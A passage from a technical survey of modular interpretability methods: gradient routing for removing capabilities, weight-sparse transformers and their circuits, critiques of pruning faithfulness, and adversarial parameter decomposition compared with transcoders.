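The methods differed more when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid half the labels in a 400-million-parameter version and then removed all four capabilities. GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed domains, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. Absorption is probably the reason, but the researchers haven't tested this directly. They also hid the labels at random, whereas a real classifier may consistently miss a particular kind of dangerous text, which a module trained on the labelled examples might not absorb.

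From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. The models kept virology and lost the other three domains, and their scores on the lost domains fell as the models grew. In absolute terms, however, larger models are still better at the removed capabilities, as Roland and colleagues note in a blog post. The tests measure how well models predict text, so they don't show whether a model would fail at a dangerous task.

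### When to name the module first

People specify more in this approach than in any described so far. They choose the capability, label the data and pick the region of the network, and training sets the weights. This helps with removal, because a developer who wants a model without virology only needs to know which weights to delete and whether the ability comes back, not how the model represents viruses. Since the region is chosen before training, nobody has to search for it after each run.

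Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Deletion also can't stop a user from putting the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share this weakness with filtering.

The developer must also decide before training starts what may need removing. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) relaxes this requirement by dividing text by source instead of subject. In its 1-billion-parameter model, each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles activates its own combination of neurons alongside shared ones. Switching off an article's combination removed facts found only in that article and kept facts that other articles shared, much as retraining without the article did. But someone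 still has to define the sources in advance, and a request to remove a subject spread over thousands of articles would not match any single source.

Specifying so much is a weakness when the goal is to discover how a model works. Labelling a module "virology" identifies the text that trained it but doesn't explain what it computes, and its neurons may be as hard to interpret as any others. Routing can also impose a division that ordinary training would not produce. Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits in their autoencoder "unnatural", and they needed a heavy penalty to achieve it. Finding a virology module in a routed network is therefore no evidence that an ordinary network has one. The unrouted tokens that became associated with "California" are more informative, because nobody had specified that Sacramento belonged there.

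## Training language models with almost all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of connections in a language model during training, then searched the trained model for small circuits. Unlike gradient routing, this method doesn't require people to name a module or choose its place before training. Neurons in ordinary networks have thousands of connections each. The same team's summary for OpenAI, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes the aim as many more neurons with only a few dozen connections each. Spreading one concept over many neurons uses up connections, so a tight limit should favour neurons that each represent one thing.

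### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models are small transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code. After every update, the training algorithm keeps a fixed fraction of the weights in each matrix, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Suppose a matrix has four weights and keeps only the two largest in magnitude. After an update they are 0.80, −0.07, 0.05 and −0.02, so the last two are set to zero. Gradients are still calculated for all four, so a weight at zero can return. If the next update gives 0.79, −0.04, 0.06 and 0.01, the third weight replaces the second. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

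Gao and colleagues start with a dense model and steadily reduce the fraction of nonzero weights over the first half of training, so about half the weights are still nonzero a quarter of the way through. They also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network, and they try to leave every neuron at least four nonzero weights so that it doesn't become permanently inactive. One part of the model, a table of which tokens tend to follow which, stays dense so that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

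### Cutting out a circuit

For each token, a transformer passes a list of numbers called the residual stream from layer to layer. Each layer reads from this list and adds its output to it. Each position in the list is called a channel. Gao and colleagues define a node as a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

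The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks by hand, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, the model has to work out whether a variable holds a set or a string to decide whether ".add" or "+=" should follow its name. In another, it has to output a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True".

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers train a mask over the nodes. Each node i has an adjustable number τᵢ, and the circuit includes the node if τᵢ is positive. All other nodes stay fixed at their average activation over the training data. The mask minimises

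L = L_task + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c is the price of a node. Csordás and colleagues trained their masks over individual weights in a similar way. One set of nodes must serve every prompt and every token in the task. The researchers look for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

This search takes a lot of tuning. For each combination of model and task, an automatic procedure runs the pruning 256 times with different settings. The researchers also rescale the pruned model's output scores, and they say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

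### How a string gets its closing quote

A Python string must close with the same type of quote that opened it, single or double. One sparse model matches the quotes almost perfectly with 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the first layer, two neurons respond to the token that opens the string. One, the detector neuron, is positive for both kinds of quote. The other, the type neuron, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

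An attention head in a later layer then copies the type to the end of the string. Any attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token so far. It multiplies the query by each key, turns the products into shares that add up to 1, and outputs the average of the values, weighted by those shares. In this circuit, the key comes from the detector neuron, the value comes from the type neuron, and the query is roughly constant.

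If the product of query and key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens, the opening quote gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94%, of the attention. The head's output is strongly positive if the string opened with a double quote and strongly negative if it opened with a single quote. This output raises the score of the matching closing quote.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, of which the circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues think an analyst could trace a circuit with so few connections without choosing a task first. Some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning outside the task. Across all the training data, one node is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. Other nodes are less consistent.

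### Counting brackets by averaging

Another task is to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and with two if it is nested inside another list. The circuit for this has three steps:

1. The token for an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and an attention head combines them into a single value that is high only at opening brackets.
2. The head's query is close to zero, so it gives every token the same share. Its output is the average of this value over the whole context, which serves as a measure of nesting depth.
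3. A second head responds only if the depth is above a threshold, and its output raises the score of the double closing bracket.

An average is a poor way to count brackets, because it also depends on the number of tokens. If an opening bracket counts as 1 and other tokens as 0, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 after 10 tokens but 0.05 after 40. A flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 after 10 tokens. Any fixed threshold that separates the two 10-token lists will misclassify the 40-token nested list as flat.

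Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full model. As nested lists got longer, the model more often closed them with only one bracket, and these errors rose as the depth signal shrank. They also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. This is some of the best evidence that a circuit describes the model it came from, because the circuit predicted the full model's mistakes on inputs not used to find it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which may mean that they average too, though other ways of tracking depth could fail there as well.

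The bracket circuit is less self-contained than the quote circuit. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges, that seem mostly to amplify existing signals. The researchers removed these channels and neurons and rescaled two nodes to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition. They also checked that replacing the removed parts with simple linear functions did little harm.

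They examined a third circuit by hand, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, and could explain it only partly. All three circuits looked simple, and each took about a researcher-day. The work included deleting nodes that the pruning had missed and changing activations to test the description of each node.

### Smaller circuits, weaker models

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary Python code. The sparse circuits were sufficient for their tasks, since they reached the target loss with every other node held at its average. They were also necessary, since holding their own nodes at their averages severely damaged the full model's performance on the task. But a part that is necessary for one task can also serve others, so a double dissociation between tasks would be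 a stronger test of whether these circuits are separate modules.

Holding a node at its average is also a fairly lenient way to remove it. A stricter test would require the circuit to keep working when the other nodes take any values they take on real text. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to satisfy in early experiments, and acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by that standard.

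For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the model's loss on predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and a lower loss, because training can choose from more possible connections and each neuron has fewer nonzero ones. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Training for longer lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

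The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Hardware is part of the reason. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form dense blocks, so the chip either uses its slower circuits or spends most of its time multiplying by zero. Gao and colleagues conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

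Another option is to limit activations instead of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for any token. They had a language model describe what activates each neuron and use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. These predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce one of the small model's own predictions. Unlike weight sparsity, this method doesn't limit the number of connections between neurons.

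### Bridges to a dense model

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a note on the method, Gao says that having to pretrain a special model is a downside, which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. The models people use are dense, so the team also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one.

They trained the sparse model alongside a set of bridges. A bridge sits before each attention block and each feedforward block. Its encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder converts them back. Besides the usual prediction error, the training minimises three kinds of mismatch:

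- The converted activations should match the real activations of the other model.
- If the dense model runs up to some block and the sparse model finishes the computation, the output should match the dense model's.
- If the sparse model runs first and the dense model finishes, the output should again match the dense model's.

A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model runs each block. Training covers only the combinations that switch between models once.

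To test the bridges, the researchers picked a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quote. They measured how its activation differed between a single-quoted and a double-quoted string, converted the difference with a bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that marked lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except" made the dense model more likely to output a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

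These two examples show that an analyst can use a channel in the sparse model to find a direction that controls the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes the type of quote through corresponding nodes and edges. The researchers chose both channels by hand, and the dense model had only four layers. There is some indirect evidence that the two kinds of model work alike, since their losses on individual tokens correlate about as well as those of two dense models trained from different seeds.

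An alternative that takes less training is to make the weights of an existing model sparse. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced each weight matrix W with the product AB of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. After some fine-tuning, GPT-2 Small in this form had a loss of 3.44. A model of the same size that the researchers trained with Gao and colleagues' method had a loss of 3.45 and needed about 140 times as many tokens.

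Removing circuits from the factorised model impaired performance on all four tasks tested. Removing them from the model trained to be sparse had almost no effect on two of the tasks, or even improved performance. This is not a close test of Gao and colleagues' results, because only about 68% of the weights were zero and because Yan and colleagues chose nodes by estimating each one's effect on the task. When Gao and colleagues compared this kind of method with learned masks, it found much larger circuits.

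### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

Learned masks can make even random networks perform a task, so in a sparse model they might also find circuits that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments and found such circuits.

Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on simple stories, with between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights each. The first of three tasks, the pronoun task, was to continue sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In the two-name task, the correct pronoun refers to the first person named, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The third task was to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

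The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori then compared them with the full models and found four problems.

Pruning could find a circuit even for a task that makes no sense. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but 30 is still a small number for a task the model had no reason to learn.

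A circuit could also omit an important step. In the full model, one attention head attended mostly to the person's name when it predicted the pronoun. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attended equally to every token. The head still worked because the circuit kept only values that were large at names and close to zero elsewhere.

Some nodes changed roles after pruning. In a circuit for the two-name task, one node had negative activations for female names, but in the full model it had positive activations for male names. At the end of the sentence, another node indicated the gender of the first person named, and the circuit used it to choose the pronoun. In the full model, that node's activation at the same point didn't depend on the first of the two names. Drori found a similar change in a node that seemed to recognise questions.

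The last problem appeared on new kinds of sentences. Drori had pruned the two-name task using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can get these sentences right by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name, which is the correct rule, or the one that doesn't match the second name. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. In "when rita was at the house, mia hugged her", the second rule gives "him".

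The full model was right on 89% of the mixed sentences and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting masks and orders of the data, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun on same-gender sentences, while others generalised properly. Pruning the same network on the same task with the same settings therefore gave unstable results, as it often does in dense models. The 77 results aren't fully independent, because all the runs used settings that Drori had tuned once for that model and task.

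Drori suggests that one cause is layer normalisation, which rescales a model's activations to a standard size. Pruning removes most of the activity, so the final normalisation divides what remains by a smaller number. Suppose one node contributes 0.5 towards the correct answer. If normalisation divides by 10 in the full model but by 1 in the pruned one, the contribution rises from 0.05 to 0.5. When Drori fixed the divisors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better to same-gender sentences in one model but worse in a smaller one, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

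Drori writes that these results "only show that the pruning algorithm is flawed", so they don't show that sparse training is a mistake. They also apply less directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero. This usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The correct prediction about long lists is also evidence that at least one of Gao and colleagues' circuits reflects the full model.

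The sixteenfold difference in circuit size is more open to doubt, because it depends entirely on pruning. If a stricter method added many nodes to the sparse circuits and few to the dense ones, much of the advantage could disappear. Drori recommends developing a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it and then comparing sparse and dense models again. A comment on Drori's post proposes harsher ablations, in which an adversary picks the combination of discarded nodes whose removal does the most damage. This could reveal important nodes that go unnoticed when all the discarded nodes are removed at once because their effects cancel.

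### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked across all the text a model was trained on to find when a single weight matters. This let them compare sparse and dense models without first choosing a task, pruning the model or extracting a circuit.

Researchers set one weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then reads the passages containing those tokens and writes 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the best function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

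To score a function, the researchers switch the weight off everywhere except where the function says it matters, and calculate

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_off is the loss with the weight off everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight on only where the function applies. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.001, the recovery is 0.9, so the function accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. The researchers then turn the weight on only where the function doesn't apply, which should recover almost nothing. A weight passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75 and the second is at most 0.25. The function must also apply to at most half of all tokens, because a function that always applies would explain nothing.

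The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the strictest test, the average score over ten new samples of text had to be reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

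An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, used a less strict test and reported 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. The stricter test widens the relative gap because many of the dense models' successes depended on which text the researchers happened to use. When the researchers drew new text, 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights remained in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m.

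This is better evidence than the pruned circuits that sparse training itself makes a model easier to read. That is especially true of the comparison between Drori's two models, which were trained on the same stories. But part of the gap may come from the number of weights. When many weights in a dense model do similar work, removing one has little effect, so there is less to describe. The percentages also depend on which language model writes the functions. Using a different one changed the percentages by up to 30 points in a less strict test, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

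Descriptions of single weights can be more specific than descriptions of whole neurons. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A description may also need to account for earlier tokens. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best function that checked only the current token scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. Letting the function check up to eight earlier tokens raised the score to 0.83.

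A description of when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does with the information. Even in the best model, most of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some of them may have a clear role that the functions can't express, because the functions can test for particular tokens nearby but not for meaning. The method automates part of the work that took researchers about a day per circuit, but someone would still have to work out how the weights combine into a module.

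## Splitting trained weights into a sum of parts

Few individual weights in a dense model have a role that can be described briefly, but combinations of weights might. Parameter decomposition looks for such combinations by writing a trained model's weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. It does this without changing the model, so researchers don't have to train a sparse model or build bridges from it to a dense one.

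### Two ways to split a matrix

Consider again the two neurons that hold a + b and a − b. Their incoming weights form a two-by-two matrix W, which is the sum of two simpler matrices, P and Q:

```
   W          P         Q
[1   1]     [1  0]   [0   1]
[1  −1]  =  [1  0] + [0  −1]
```

P and Q are both rank-one matrices, meaning that each is the product of a column and a row of numbers. In P, the row (1, 0) selects a, and the column (1, 1) adds it to both neurons. In Q, the row (0, 1) selects b, and the column (1, −1) adds it to one neuron and subtracts it from the other. When b is zero, Q contributes nothing, so removing all or half of it makes no difference. P depends only on a, whereas each neuron depends on both a and b.

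W also splits by row, into a part that computes a + b and a part that computes a − b. The data, as well as the weights, determine what counts as a part. If inputs usually contain only a or only b, splitting by column is better, because one part is usually enough for each input. But if a and b always have the same size, with equal or opposite signs, each input leaves one of the two neurons at zero, so it needs only one part when W is split by row and two when W is split by column.

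Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four aims for the components:

- They add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Any set that contains the needed components gives the right output, whatever else it contains.
- Each component is as simple as possible. Otherwise the whole network could count as a single component.

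The requirement about sets rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables. Such a decomposition would have a separate component for every training example, each giving the right output for that example alone, and a leftover component that makes the total equal the original weights. Every example would need just one component, but the components would explain nothing about the network. This decomposition fails the requirement because switching on the components for other examples would spoil the output.

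### From whole-network components to random ablations

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the earliest of these methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the k components with the largest estimated effects and adjusts them to match the original network's output. Other loss terms make the components add up to the original weights and keep their matrices close to low rank.

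In one test, Braun and colleagues applied their method to the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions. Its weights form a matrix with two rows and five columns, one column per feature. A standard technique such as singular value decomposition can split this matrix into at most two rank-one parts. Their method found five parts, which pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns but were about 11% too short.

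The method needed too much memory for real models, because each component took up as much as the whole network. It was also very sensitive to its settings, especially k, which nobody would know in advance for a language model. And gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component completely.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, tackled all three problems. They used rank-one subcomponents, each confined to one weight matrix, and left it to a later step to group these into larger components. Instead of choosing k, they trained small networks to predict how important each subcomponent is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then multiplied the subcomponent by

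m = g + (1 − g)r

where g is the predicted importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays whole. One with g = 0.4 keeps between 40% and 100% of its strength, and one with g = 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. Training requires the network to give its original output despite these random ablations, and a penalty pushes every g down. An importance should therefore stay high only if weakening the subcomponent would do harm. Learned weight masks use a similar penalty, but they apply to a whole task, whereas these importances change with every input.

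The new method recovered the five columns with less than 1% error in their length. It also contradicted the older method on another toy network, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. The older method had split the network's output matrix into about 100 components, one per function. The new one found 50 subcomponents that the network used together on almost any input, so the three researchers treated the matrix as one indivisible component. They attribute the earlier result to a bad choice of k. But they say they had been unsure of the right answer for this matrix, so even a toy network doesn't always provide a clear test.

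### Why the ablations need an adversary

Random ablations can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a method marks 100 components as unneeded, but each one changes an output by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. Removing all 100 leaves the output unchanged. Scaling each by a random amount typically shifts it by only about 0.3, because most of the errors still cancel. But removing just the 50 that push downwards shifts it by 5. An analyst who removed a few of these supposedly unneeded components to edit the model could therefore change its output unexpectedly.

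Adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, looks for these damaging combinations. As the subcomponents train, an optimiser called the adversary adjusts each r to make the network's output as wrong as possible. It can weaken a subcomponent only as far as the predicted importance allows. Training can respond by raising the importance of subcomponents that cancel, or by changing the subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues minimise

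L = β₁L_adversary + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_leftover

The first two terms measure the error under adversarial and random ablations, and L_importance penalises high importances. L_leftover shrinks the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

L_frequency discourages using one rank-one subcomponent for two unrelated jobs. A subcomponent that is fully important s times in a batch adds s log₂(1 + s) to this term, before averaging. One subcomponent used 1,000 times adds about 9,970, while two used 500 times each add about 8,970 together, so the penalty is lower when the jobs are split.

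An adversarial test can also be too strict. When a network stores many circuits in superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise, which normally averages out. An unrestricted adversary could remove only the circuits whose noise has one sign, and so make a sensible decomposition fail. In their evaluations, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same ablations for every passage in a batch, so it is more likely to find systematic faults than accidents of a single passage. They don't have a firm answer to how robust a decomposition needs to be.

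### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. Each token needed 205 of them on average.

A separate network predicted the importances. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model under study. The decomposition processed about a quarter as many tokens as the model's original training.

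The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the share of the original training that would have produced the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random partial ablations | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

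The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes most of what the model learned after the first eighth of its training. The model is also robust only to a weak adversary. After 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 160 steps, it was 25. VPD therefore meets the requirement about sets only approximately.

### Comparison with transcoders

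The main alternative is a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate one of the model's feedforward layers. It has many more units, called latents, than the layer does, but only a few are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Neither kind reuses the model's weights, so a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output using a different computation from the one the layer performs.

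VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's activations, when both had the same number of active parts. This held for three ways of counting the parts. But the comparison favoured VPD because it trains on the model's final output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. One set of these transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

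But those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they had trained in. When transcoders trained on the original model's activations instead received the imperfect output of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by between 2.9 and 3.5. Others had trained on imperfect inputs and did badly on clean ones, which suggests that they had learned to correct one another's errors. VPD's loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in all the conditions tested. This is better evidence than the sparsity comparison that VPD's parts belong to the original model.

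Transcoders are also prone to feature splitting. With a larger dictionary of latents, a broad feature such as "city" may split into European cities, Asian cities and so on, even if the model makes no such distinction. VPD has less freedom to do this. If it replaced one subcomponent with many narrow copies, the ablations would often leave several copies partly on, and their combined output would be too large.

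Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running VPD with half, one, two and four times the baseline number of subcomponents. The number of subcomponents active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their available latents.

A second test is less convincing. In it, 57% of the latents in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. VPD's subcomponents often lack even one close match in another run, so a low rate of multiple matches doesn't show much.

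### Attention spread over several heads

Attention heads make poor modules partly because one computation can be spread across several of them. In this model, most subcomponents of an attention matrix cover all the heads in a layer.

In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are important for more than 96% of tokens. Together they direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, every head that had attended to recent tokens did so much less. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on this pattern.

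Other pairs are more selective. One query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one of its partners is a key subcomponent that responds to "it". The pair picks out phrases like "it is", but only roughly, because a verb may also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### A princess and a bracket

To trace a whole prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the subcomponents that produce this prediction, first by removing those it didn't seem to need.

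This left six subcomponents, which raised the probability to 0.895. Four of them use attention in the last layer to send the position of "lost" the information that "princess" is female. The other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same search on "The prince lost his crown" also found six subcomponents, and when the model ran the princess sentence with those, it predicted "his". The model may treat male pronouns as a default.

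This explanation leaves out most of the computation. When the adversary could ablate everything outside the six subcomponents, the probability of "her" dropped below 0.0005. A new search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of only 0.443 under attack. The six can produce "her", but they can't suppress the other parts of the model that favour different words. Drori's small circuits in sparse models had a similar fault. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to explain all 150 subcomponents. One of those on the main path responds to scientific text as well as to women's names.

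The other case was closing the bracket in "< u , v >". The search with the adversary kept 158 subcomponents, compared with 14 without it. Attention in the second layer brings forward information about the opening bracket, which helps trigger a more specific search for opening brackets in the third layer.

Removing two feedforward subcomponents from the full model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046. Much of the lost probability went to other closing symbols, so the model could still detect that a bracket was open, but not which kind. This is good evidence that the subcomponents have a specific role, because the ablation was done in the full model and left a related ability intact.

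### Editing one subcomponent by hand

A rank-one subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so an engineer can change its effect without retraining. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o".

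The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples struck a better balance between making the intended change and limiting side effects. One trained on 10 examples did better on text near the emoticons but worse across the whole dataset. The researchers say they cherry-picked the task because the model has a few subcomponents that deal almost exclusively with emoticons. Hand edits may be most useful when examples are scarce, but one favourable case isn't enough to establish that.

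### Different seeds, different parts

In an appendix, the researchers tested whether VPD finds the same subcomponents when it decomposes the same model with a new random seed. For each subcomponent in one run, they found the most similar one in another run, then averaged these similarities. The average was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents, which match only if both directions do, the average was 0.28.

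Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81, and cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61. Transcoders trained on the model's final output scored 0.44 and 0.35, so the low scores may be due more to that training target than to splitting weights. VPD uses a similar number of subcomponents each time but not the same ones, so an analyst would have to interpret many of them from scratch.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suggest that a range of decompositions may describe a network equally well, with no single set of true mechanisms. They also note that it is a philosophical assumption that real networks have true mechanisms at all. If they are right, a subcomponent can still be a useful and accurate description, but finding it in one run is no reason to call it *the* module for its job.

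They also acknowledge that the model is small and that the method has no general measure of a component's simplicity. They add that their diagrams of a prediction show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not the function that connects them.

### Sparse factors instead of an adversary

The sparse factors A and B that Yan and colleagues put in place of a trained matrix W also split it into rank-one parts. In this method, Sparse Weight Decomposition, the researchers choose the factors to minimise the average of

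‖hW − hAB‖²

where h is a list of activations that the matrix W receives on sample text. They fix the total number of nonzero weights in advance, then improve A while holding B still, and B while holding A still. This needs neither a network to predict importances nor an adversary.

It therefore takes much less compute. On one matrix in GPT-2 Small, the method came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens, while the trained alternatives needed about a million. Yan and colleagues also applied it to single matrices in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B. It can also work without text, by matching the original weights directly. At 75% sparsity, this version stayed closer to the original weights but predicted text less well.

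At equal loss, circuits from Sparse Weight Decomposition needed fewer connections than those from transcoders or a modified version of VPD. The comparison with VPD is weak for two reasons. The original VPD didn't get close enough to the model's loss, so Yan and colleagues trained it to match one layer's activations instead of the final output. VPD also doesn't penalise the number of connections in each part, which Sparse Weight Decomposition limits. Exact factorisations with dense parts were a better control. They also needed more connections, so the savings come from sparsity and not from factorising alone.

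Sparse Weight Decomposition doesn't require the model to use only a few parts for each input, or require that the remaining parts be safe to remove in any combination. Yan and colleagues found that some parts interact through the activation function that follows them, and they warn against treating every part as independent.

### Settings and labels

Neither method requires users to specify a task before splitting the weights, but users make many other choices. For VPD, they choose the text, the number of subcomponents available and the coefficient of each term in the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues say the importance penalty and the two learning rates, one of them for the adversary, usually need the most tuning. A penalty that is too strong ruins the reconstruction, while one that is too weak leaves too many subcomponents active. For Sparse Weight Decomposition, users set the number of nonzero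 weights and choose the tasks used to extract circuits.

The parts also come unlabelled. Bushnaq and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, to label each of the 10,000 most active subcomponents in about eight words, based on up to 30 examples. Its labels didn't reflect that some subcomponents respond to a token's position near the start of a text, not to its meaning. To label six parts of a circuit for comparing numbers, Yan and colleagues looked at the text that activated each part most. Four parts seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two syntax or names.

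Grouping subcomponents into larger components requires another setting, which Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune carefully. Their procedure groups subcomponents that are important for the same token, so it can fail to group a query and a key that work together from different positions. They mostly studied the subcomponents individually.

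## What people decide in each approach

All eight approaches, including parameter decomposition, combine human choices with learned structure, in different proportions. People can make five separate decisions:

- Naming the function. Someone decides that a model should have a module for virology, or asks which weights do addition.
- Labelling or grouping data. Someone marks the texts about virology, or decides where one document ends and the next begins.
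- Fixing the number and size of modules.
- Setting the routing or the penalty, which determines how inputs reach modules or how strongly training favours separate ones.
- Judging what a finished module does.

A designer can make one of these decisions without making the others. EMO's designers, for example, group text by document but don't name any subjects.

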